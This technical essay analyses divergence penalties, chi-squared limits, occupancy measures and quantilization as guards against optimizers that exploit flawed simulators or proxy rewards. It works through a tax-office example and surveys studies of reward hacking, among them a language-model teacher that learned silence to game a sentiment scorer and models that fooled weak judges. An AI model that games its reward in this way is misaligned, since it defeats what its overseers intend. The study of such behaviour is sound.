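$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat g(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

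where $\hat g(a)$ is the simulated gain from choice $a$.

### The exponential solution

The best policy multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the simulated gain:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat g(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat g(a)/\beta}$$

The number $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, take logarithms and rearrange to get $\hat g(a)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the old probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

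$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Any other policy therefore has an objective value lower than that of $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to analyze language models.

A very large $\beta$ leaves the old policy almost unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the choice with the highest simulated gain among those the old policy allows. A choice that had zero probability under the old policy still has zero probability under the new one, whatever its gain.

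### How a rare exploit takes over

As a made-up example, suppose a tax office responds to late returns in three ways. It sends a reminder in 89.99% of cases, telephones in 10%, and freezes the taxpayer's bank account in 0.01%. A simulator estimates the gains at 0, 1 and 10, respectively. The first two estimates are right, but the true gain from freezing an account is −10, because the simulator leaves out the businesses that fail without access to their money.

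| | Reminder | Telephone | Freeze | KL divergence | Simulated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 89.99% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| $\beta=5$ | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.07% | 0.003 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| $\beta=2$ | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.068 | 0.290 | 0.015 |
| $\beta=1$ | 26.7% | 8.1% | 65.3% | 5.4 | 6.61 | −6.45 |

With $\beta=5$, the new policy is slightly better than the old one. With $\beta=2$, it loses most of the old policy's value, although simulated welfare nearly triples. With $\beta=1$, the office freezes two-thirds of accounts and calls less often than it used to.

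This happens because the multiplier is exponential. Lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 1 raises the multiplier for telephoning from 1.2 to 2.7, and the multiplier for freezing from 7.4 to about 22,000. An exploit with old probability $p$ and simulated gain $g$ begins to dominate the new policy once $\beta$ falls to about $g/\log(1/p)$, which is 1.09 here. An exploit's rarity under the old policy lowers this threshold only slightly, because the threshold depends on $p$ only through a logarithm. If the office froze one account in a million, the threshold would still be 0.72.

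The penalty also gives up most of the available improvement. Telephoning everyone would have a true value of 1, but the best true value for any $\beta$ is about 0.113, at a $\beta$ slightly above 4. When $\beta$ is below about 2.7, the new policy is worse than the status quo. The office would have to lower $\beta$ to 0.46 to make telephone calls as common as reminders, and at that setting it would freeze practically every account. KL divergence penalizes a departure from the existing policy at the same rate whether the simulator's estimate of it is right or wrong. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes about language models trained on automatically checked answers, the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction.

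### A limit instead of a penalty

When a hard limit on KL divergence binds, the matching $\beta$ is the simulated welfare the optimizer would gain per unit of extra divergence if the limit were loosened slightly. In the example, a limit of 0.003 gives roughly the policy in the $\beta=5$ row.

The penalty and the limit give different results when the error is large, as they did in the straight-line tax model. Suppose the simulated gain from freezing an account were 100 instead of 10. With the penalty still at $\beta=5$, the office would freeze 99.998% of accounts, and the true value would be −10. With the limit unchanged, it would freeze 0.15% of them, and the true value would be 0.087, a little below the status quo. The results differ because the penalty for adopting a choice outright can't exceed $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is 46 for freezing accounts, so a large enough error can always outweigh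 it.

### The penalty as insurance

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to playing a game in which the decision-maker picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then lowers the rewards of the choices that the policy favors. The adversary incurs its own penalty, which rises exponentially with each reduction. The penalty on divergence can therefore be read as protection against a distorted reward.

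Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which distortions the insurance covers. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which the simulator overstates the gain from choice $a$. The policy is covered if

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1$$

and its true value is then at least as high as the value of the penalized objective. Their results extend to decisions over many periods, where an action's long-run value replaces its immediate gain. The most harmful distortion allowed is $\beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)\big)$, so the adversary takes most from the choices whose probability has risen most. Against the best policy, the adversary makes all the choices equally good. With $\beta=5$ in the tax office, it lowers telephoning from 1 and freezing from 10 to 0.1126, and raises reminders from zero to the same figure.

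This guarantee fails in many cases where a policy could exploit the simulator. With no distortion, the sum in the condition is exactly 1. If the simulator overstates some gains and understates none, the sum exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer applies, whatever the value of $\beta$. The tax office example is such a case. At $\beta=5$, the policy's true value is 0.1122, just below the floor of 0.1126 that the guarantee would give. At $\beta=1$, the true value is −6.4, far below the floor of 1.2.

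A weaker floor does hold for every pattern of error. Solving the original problem with $\Delta$ in place of the simulated gain shows how much of the policy's score can come from error, which gives

$$\sum_a\pi^*(a)\,g(a)\;\ge\;\beta\log Z-\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}$$

where $g$ is the true gain. For $\beta=5$ this floor is 0.086, and for $\beta=1$ it is −9.6. The last term stays finite only if large overstatements are exponentially rare under the existing policy. If they are more common than that, there is no floor at any price.

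### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy (the anchor), some policies have arbitrarily high measured reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

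Their construction is short. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$, and raise the total probability of all outcomes that score above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities as they were. These outcomes score at least $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the whole expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

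Suppose the probability of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy seeks out extreme outcomes 1% of the time, which raises its average score by about 15 and produces a divergence of 0.15. With a threshold of a million, it seeks them out once in 100,000 times, and the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the tail were light, with a probability $e^{-t}$ of scoring above $t$, the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 10 however high the threshold.

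Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true utility is light-tailed under the reference policy, a policy with a tiny divergence from it has almost the same true utility, so the measured gain is almost entirely error. "Catastrophic" here means that the new policy is no better than the old one, though it need not be worse.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but note that an optimizer may not find them. They also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit.

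To see which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, programs that learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random words and word fragments, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model as well. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.

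So heavy tails probably don't explain why language models exploit these reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because answers with a large error also tend to be bad. The tax office's most overrated choice is likewise its most harmful one, and this does damage even with only three choices and no heavy tail.

### When the anchor is a prediction

A KL limit can also fail because of the anchor. Developers of language models rarely have a trusted policy written down, so they use a model that learned to predict what people write as the anchor. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to such a predictor does not keep it close to the people the predictor imitates.

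Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distance does. Suppose trusted officials never take a certain action, but a predictor trained on their records gives it a probability of 0.1% because the records don't rule it out. A new policy that copies the predictor exactly, and so takes the action 0.1% of the time, has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the officials.

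The main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the officials and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event, such as a particular kind of crisis, and from then on predicts that the officials will do whatever maximizes the reward. The data can't count against the variant, because both have made the same predictions so far. The variant's program needs only a few more lines to describe the event and the reward. If these take $k$ bits, the variant keeps at least $2^{-k}$ of the original hypothesis's weight.

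An optimizer can wait for the event and then follow the variant. Its total divergence from the predictor is at most about $k$ bits, however long it goes on maximizing the reward. More training data barely helps. It raises the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

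They then trained a language model to see whether it would behave the same way. The model played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was an automatic sentiment scorer's rating of how positive the student's replies were. A second copy of the model, Mixtral, played the student and served as the anchor. A fixed penalty was either too weak to matter once the teacher had found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the teacher never learned anything, so the researchers set a hard KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

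The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Mutual silence is a simple pattern that the anchor readily continues once it has begun, so the first few silences used most of the teacher's allowed divergence and later ones added little. When allowed 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

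A budget of 10 nats would keep the teacher close to real teachers only if real teachers fell silent like this in about one conversation in 22,000, which Cohen and colleagues find implausible. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, since the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, but it supports the claim that an optimizer can push a predictor into simple behavior with little divergence and keep it there. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per word doesn't rule it out.

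Their alternative is a pessimistic predictor. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the predictor asks a person for help. If the true description of the officials is among the hypotheses, the predictor never gives an action more probability than the officials do, so a KL limit measured from the predictor is at least as strict as one measured from the officials. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor for a large model. The predictor may also ask for help often at first, although an earlier proof shows the requests become rare over time.

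### A written law with a bounded score

Neither attack fully applies to a planner that anchors to a written tax schedule and maximizes a bounded welfare score. The text of a law is not a prediction, and it applies even in years unlike any before, so it doesn't become vague in the situations that Cohen and colleagues worry about.

The learned-anchor problem arises again when the analyst estimates the applied policy from records. Simão and colleagues assume that all actions are equally likely where there are no recorded cases, which leaves an optimizer almost unconstrained there. A planner that uses a language model's prediction of what legislators would do as its anchor would be fully exposed to the problem.

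A bounded score rules out the construction with vanishing divergence. If every outcome scores between zero and $R$, then by a standard inequality, the average score of a policy within divergence $\delta$ of the old one differs from the old policy's by at most $R\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With $\delta=0.01$, the true and simulated averages can each change by at most about 7% of the range. Heavy-tailed incomes don't change this, because the theorem concerns how scores vary across the planner's choices, not how incomes vary across people. But Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a score can itself make it wrong. A welfare score with a floor might be the same for a severe recession and a total collapse, and the planner would then have no reason to avoid the collapse.

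The plain exponential takeover can happen without a heavy tail or a learned anchor. A written law becomes vulnerable to it once the analyst smooths the law to make the divergence finite. Under the even smoothing described earlier, each illegal rate has a probability of about 0.24%, and adopting any of them outright incurs a penalty of about $6\beta$. If the error for one of these rates equals the whole range $R$, $\beta$ must be at least $0.7R$ to keep that rate's probability below 1%. With $\beta$ that large, a rate that is truly better by a tenth of the range becomes only 16% more likely than before.

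Smoothing with a normal distribution protects much better against distant errors. With the same two-point standard deviation as before, moving from 30% to 95% incurs a penalty of about $528\beta$, compared with $0.125\beta$ for a move of one point. This protection comes almost entirely from the analyst's decision to treat distant rates as improbable, which is a judgment about where the simulator fails. Analysts who use penalties based on chi-squared divergence or on occupancy make this judgment in other ways.

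### The penalty in language-model training

Developers of language models have the most practical experience with KL penalties. After a model has learned to predict text, they use reinforcement learning to improve its answers and often penalize it for departing from the original model. Their use of the penalty varies with how much they trust the reward.

Many researchers have dropped the penalty when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model, which is prone to exploitation, with a direct check of the final answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work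 better in mathematics. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that the penalty slows training, but warn that dropping it risks exploitation of the reward when that reward comes from a learned model or another language model acting as judge.

A tax simulator belongs with the learned rewards, since no program can check its welfare figures against the truth. The evidence that a KL penalty helps with such rewards is weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a model against a weak judge with penalty weights from zero to 0.1. A stronger judge detected similar exploitation at every weight. This would be expected if the model can exploit the weak judge without moving far from the original model, because the penalty would then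 have little effect.

The penalty has other benefits. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, training without the penalty went faster at first, but performance later declined while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model also did better on general tests throughout, which suggests it had forgotten less. In a tax code, the closest equivalent to these general abilities may be the features that serve purposes the simulator leaves out.

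Some disappointing results may come from faulty code. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that several common ways to program the penalty don't optimize it. One adds the sampled log ratio directly to the training loss, where its average effect on the model is zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model towards the anchor. In one of their models, with a penalty weight of 0.05, a correct version outperformed the most popular version by 6% on tests like the training tasks and by 19% on other subjects. Raising the weight lowered performance even with correct code. Anyone who relies on a penalty to keep a tax planner near existing law should therefore measure how far the resulting policy is from that law.

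Other researchers adjust the penalty's strength during training. *fg-expo* (2026) describes a penalty that loosens when the model is failing at a batch of questions and tightens when it is succeeding. This is sensible when success means answering correctly. But exploiting a simulator also looks like success, so the rule would tighten the penalty only after the planner had found an exploit, and would give a planner with poor simulated results more room to look for one.

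Many methods now update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces it with a recent version of the model during long training runs, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a slowly moving average of the model. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far, because performance deteriorated quickly when the original model was the reference. Even with this change, the usual KL penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving.

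*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed anchor can hold back learning. It constructs a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic learning method steadily raises the average reward, but for a long time it lowers the probability of the best answer, almost to zero, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty for diverging from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow a nearly optimal final policy, and a weak penalty counteracts the drop only after the probability is already very low. Resetting the anchor to the latest policy allows a strong penalty at each stage and still reaches the optimum.

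That optimum maximizes the measured reward, which Huang and colleagues take to be the true goal. If a planner's simulator is flawed, a method that reliably reaches this maximum will reliably exploit the flaws.

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the divergence penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, the slope of the average reward as the policy changes. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in behavior causes a large change in reward, so their penalty steers training towards flatter regions. In their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty and prevented a model from fooling its judge. They do not show that it avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. The straight-line tax model has this kind of error, because its revenue curve is smooth all the way to the false maximum at 85%.

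## Measuring closeness by actions, outcomes or support

The KL penalties of the last section compare the actions that two policies choose. Policies that choose nearly the same actions can still lead to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a program doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The program's reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learns to give slightly less than a standard controller would. This small difference is enough for the patient's glucose to settle far outside the healthy range.

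The same can happen with a public benefit. Suppose officials stop payments to 1% of current recipients each month, a new policy raises this to 2%, and nobody who loses the benefit gets it back. The KL divergence between the old and new decisions is only 0.004 per case. But if nearly everyone starts on the benefit and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, the share of discounted time spent without it rises from 50% to 67%. A simulator that includes the savings but not the hardship will show the new policy as an improvement.

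This is a version of a counterexample that Laidlaw and colleagues use to prove that a penalty on action divergence can't guarantee an improvement. Their proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and holds however fast the penalty rises. Over a longer horizon, a smaller change in each decision is enough to shift the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how much time each policy spends in each situation. For one-off decisions, such as the tax office's response to a late return, the action divergence and the occupancy divergence are equal.

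### How far to trust a correlated proxy

A proxy is a reward used in place of the true one, such as simulated welfare in place of real welfare. Laidlaw and colleagues call it a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the existing policy. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the existing policy.

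One of their examples is a highway where a few automated cars merge among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. An optimizer that maximizes average speed learns to park a car on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the parked car wait forever.

Let $\hat G$ and $G$ be the gains in average proxy reward and average true reward over the existing policy. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the existing policy. If the new policy never enters a situation or takes an action that the old one avoids entirely, then

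$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

where $d_\pi$ and $d_{\pi_0}$ are the new and old occupancy measures. With $r=0.8$, the square root of $1-r^2$ is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.25, the true gain is at least $(0.5-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=0.25$. If the divergence is 1, the bound is $(0.5-0.6)/0.8$, which is negative and guarantees nothing.

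To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the existing policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in occupancy can shift the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder's average shifts by $\hat G-rG$, so applying the inequality to the remainder and rearranging gives the bound.

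The same inequality, applied to the proxy alone, shows that $\hat G$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A gain of 0.5 at a divergence of 0.25 is therefore the best case possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $r$:

$$G\;\ge\;r\,\hat G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-\hat G^2)}$$

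This raises the guarantee in the example from 0.25 to 0.4, but the guarantee is still negative at a divergence of 1. Both bounds reach zero when the proxy gain is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the largest gain possible at the same divergence. With a correlation of 0.8, a reform has to achieve 60% of that largest gain before either bound guarantees an improvement. The threshold is 31% with a correlation of 0.95 and 87% with a correlation of 0.5.

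A reform that fails this test at full scale also fails at any smaller scale, much as we found for mixtures in a wrong simulator. If a government permanently applies the new policy in a random tenth of cases, for example, $\hat G$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ both fall to a tenth of their size, so their ratio stays the same.

The bound can also be too strict. For every $r$ below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards without going outside what the status quo policy already does, yet no policy has a positive bound. An optimizer that maximizes the bound then stays at the status quo.

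The analyst also has to know the correlation $r$. If a reward model's squared error under the existing policy averages at most 20% of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least 0.8. An analyst can measure this error for recorded outcomes such as employment or revenue, but not for parts of welfare that nobody records.

Liu and colleagues' method helps somewhat when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Their optimizer guards only against such sums and reports the weights under which the policy does worst. A finance ministry could learn, for instance, that a reform does badly only if rural employment matters far more than the model assumes. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

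### Chi-squared and KL on a rare exploit

The tax office from the last section fits the worked example. Its simulator estimates the gain from freezing an account as 10 when the true gain is −10, but the existing policy freezes accounts so rarely that the correlation between simulated and true gains is still 0.80.

With a limit $\delta$ on chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)=\pi_0(a)\left[1+\sqrt{\delta}\;\frac{\hat g(a)-m}{s}\right]$$

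as long as no probability becomes negative. Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated gains under the existing policy.

| Limit on chi-squared | Reminder | Telephone | Freeze | Simulated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (status quo) | 89.99% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 0.25 | 75.6% | 24.2% | 0.17% | 0.259 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 61.2% | 38.5% | 0.32% | 0.417 | 0.352 |
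| 9 | 3.7% | 95.4% | 0.95% | 1.049 | 0.859 |

The best true value under a KL penalty of any weight was 0.113. The chi-squared limit does much better because each probability rises linearly with the simulated gain, not exponentially. The office can therefore telephone far more often before the freezes multiply.

This advantage depends on the exploit being rare under the existing policy. If the office already froze one account in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand, the correlation would be about −0.05, and any step in the direction the simulator favors would do harm.

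Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if a rare action has probability $p$ under the old policy, a chi-squared limit lets the new policy raise that probability to something proportional to $\sqrt p$, and a KL limit to something proportional to $1/\log(1/p)$. Under a chi-squared limit of 1, an action that used to occur once in a hundred cases can rise to 11%, and one that occurred once in a million can rise to 0.1%. Under a KL limit of 1, the same actions can rise to 36% and 9.5%.

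### Copying the cases that went well

Russo came to chi-squared divergence from a method that uses no simulator. An organization collects records of past cases, keeps those that ended in success, and imitates the actions in them. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid x)=\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x,a)}{V(x)}$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the success rate after action $a$ in situation $x$ and $V(x)$ is the overall success rate there. Probabilities again rise in a straight line with the gain. Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution of a trust-region problem with a chi-squared limit, and that the data set the limit. It equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of success rates across actions to their mean. The success rate in each situation improves by at least that proportion.

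With exact success rates, the method can't lower the overall success rate, but it may barely raise it. Suppose two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Copying successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

The guarantee fails if success is only a proxy for the reward. In one of Russo's examples, 99 options have volatile rewards that average 0.5 and one has steady rewards that average 0.9. If success means a reward above a moderately high threshold, copying successes favors the steady option even more than the faithful method does. If the threshold is very high, copying successes favors the volatile options, which occasionally produce very high rewards, and the average reward falls. A job-training program could make the same mistake by defining success as a very high salary.

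### Five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action and occupancy penalties in five tasks, each with a plausible proxy, a known true reward and a base policy as the anchor:

- **Traffic:** the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during Covid-19.
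- **Glucose:** the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The base policy imitates a standard insulin controller.
- **Gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered. The base policy is a good one with 10% random actions.
- **Language model:** a small model of human preferences is the proxy and a much larger one plays the part of the truth. The base policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

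The occupancy measure of a large problem is too large to list, so the researchers estimated the ratio of new to old occupancy with a discriminator, a neural network trained to classify which of the two policies a situation came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio. Averaging the ratio minus one over runs of the new policy then gives the chi-squared divergence. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, whose reward is the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the ratio.

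To keep training stable, they clipped the penalty and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. This discards some of the largest ratios, which chi-squared divergence is meant to punish, so the penalty for a very rare exploit may be smaller than the theory requires.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

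| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Situations, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| Situations, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
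| Situations and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalties on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement over the base policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the best occupancy penalties produced about 85% of the improvement achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, which is the closest of the five tasks to public policy, the best occupancy penalty produced only 21%.

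The evidence here favors occupancy over actions more strongly than it favors chi-squared over KL. In the pandemic task, KL did better than chi-squared whether closeness was measured by actions or by situations. In the language-model task the medians were close, but a separate judge preferred the answers from one of the five KL runs to the original model's only 12% of the time. All five chi-squared runs scored between 52% and 54%.

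These results also come from the best weights, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward, something no government can do. Halving the weight on situation KL in the pandemic task from 0.012 to 0.006 lowered the median from −10.60 to −58.08, which is worse than having no penalty. In the glucose task, even the largest chi-squared weight on situations and actions gave −113.3, well below the base policy, perhaps because errors in the discriminator outweighed the reward.

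Encouragingly, in all four tasks with occupancy penalties, the best chi-squared result came at a weight of 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation. According to the theorem, this is the right weight for a correlation of 0.98.

### Capping the ratio of new to old probability

Quantilization limits the ratio of new to old probabilities for every action, whereas chi-squared divergence limits it on average. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization as an alternative to full optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the danger of full optimization with a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

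*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a quantilizer as ranking actions by their score and keeping the best ones, up to a share $q$ of the existing policy's probability. It then chooses among these in proportion to their probabilities under the existing policy, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Therefore, if the harm that the score leaves out averages at most $k$ under the existing policy, it averages at most $k/q$ under the new one.

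In the tax office, the simulator overstates the gain from a freeze by 20, and freezes make up 0.01% of cases, so $k$ is 0.002. With $q$ at 10%, the office telephones in 99.9% of cases and freezes accounts in 0.1%. The simulated value is 1.009 and the unmodelled harm is 0.02, so the true value is 0.989, close to the maximum of 1.

A smaller $q$ raises the simulated value further, but the true value falls to 0.89 at $q=1\%$, −0.1 at 0.1% and −10 at 0.01%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting a parameter in this way can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once. It also asks where the trusted distribution and the estimate of harm would come from. The existing policy gives a government a partial answer, because people already live with whatever unmodelled harm it does.

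The guarantee holds only if the unmodelled effects are harms, or at least if any benefits are limited. Suppose half of a policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden harm is zero, but a quantilizer with $q$ at 50% might keep only the harmful half. It could lose an old rule's unmodelled benefits in the same way. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, only exact imitation of the existing policy has any guarantee.

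The cap must also apply to whole policies rather than single steps. If it lets each year's action become twice as likely, a ten-year sequence of actions can become 1,024 times as likely.

The experimental support is modest. Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three games with flawed scores, and they beat full optimizers in all three. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied in only one game, which was one of those two.

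### When the simulator's dynamics are wrong

In the five tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues, only the reward is wrong. They train and test each policy in the same simulator, so the simulator's predictions of a policy's outcomes are correct. A social simulator may be wrong about both which outcome a law will produce and how good that outcome is.

The theorem still holds for the occupancy that the simulator predicts, but the real occupancy may differ. If rewards span a range $R$, the true average reward can be lower than predicted by up to $R$ times the total variation distance between the predicted and real occupancies. The guaranteed gain in the worked example was 0.25 standard deviations. If rewards span four standard deviations, a simulator error that puts 6.25% of the time in the wrong situations can cancel that gain.

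A penalty on predicted occupancy doesn't reliably reduce this error. If the simulator leaves out emigration, a tax that drives people abroad will appear to leave the population almost unchanged, and the penalty will be small. Comparing actions avoids this problem because it requires only the text of the two laws. The reason for looking at outcomes still applies to social simulators, and so does the bound as one part of a longer calculation, but the scores in the table don't carry over.

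*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the reward is right but the simulated dynamics are wrong. The tasks require a robot hand to grasp, pour and push objects. A policy trained freely in simulation learns tricks that fail on the real robot, such as hitting the table hard to trap a ball. The paper's method, SCORE, limits the policy to the support of one learned from real demonstrations. Training can make any action in that support arbitrarily common, but it can't add new ones.

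The base policy is a network that turns an observation and some random noise into an action. Yu and colleagues trained it on 890 human demonstrations across eight tasks and then froze it. In simulation, a second network learns to choose the noise instead of sampling it at random, so every action is one the base policy could have produced. The full version of SCORE also adds a small correction to each action, which takes the action slightly outside the base policy's support.

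| Average success over eight tasks | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained learning | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Choice of noise only (strict support) | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE (noise and small corrections) | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulated tasks were deliberately harder than the real ones, so the base policy scored very low on them. Unconstrained learning greatly improved the simulated score but halved the real-world score. SCORE more than doubled the real-world score to 89.9%, though the policy that strictly obeys the support constraint reached 79.2%. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, so the results for single tasks are rough, but the differences between the averages are large.

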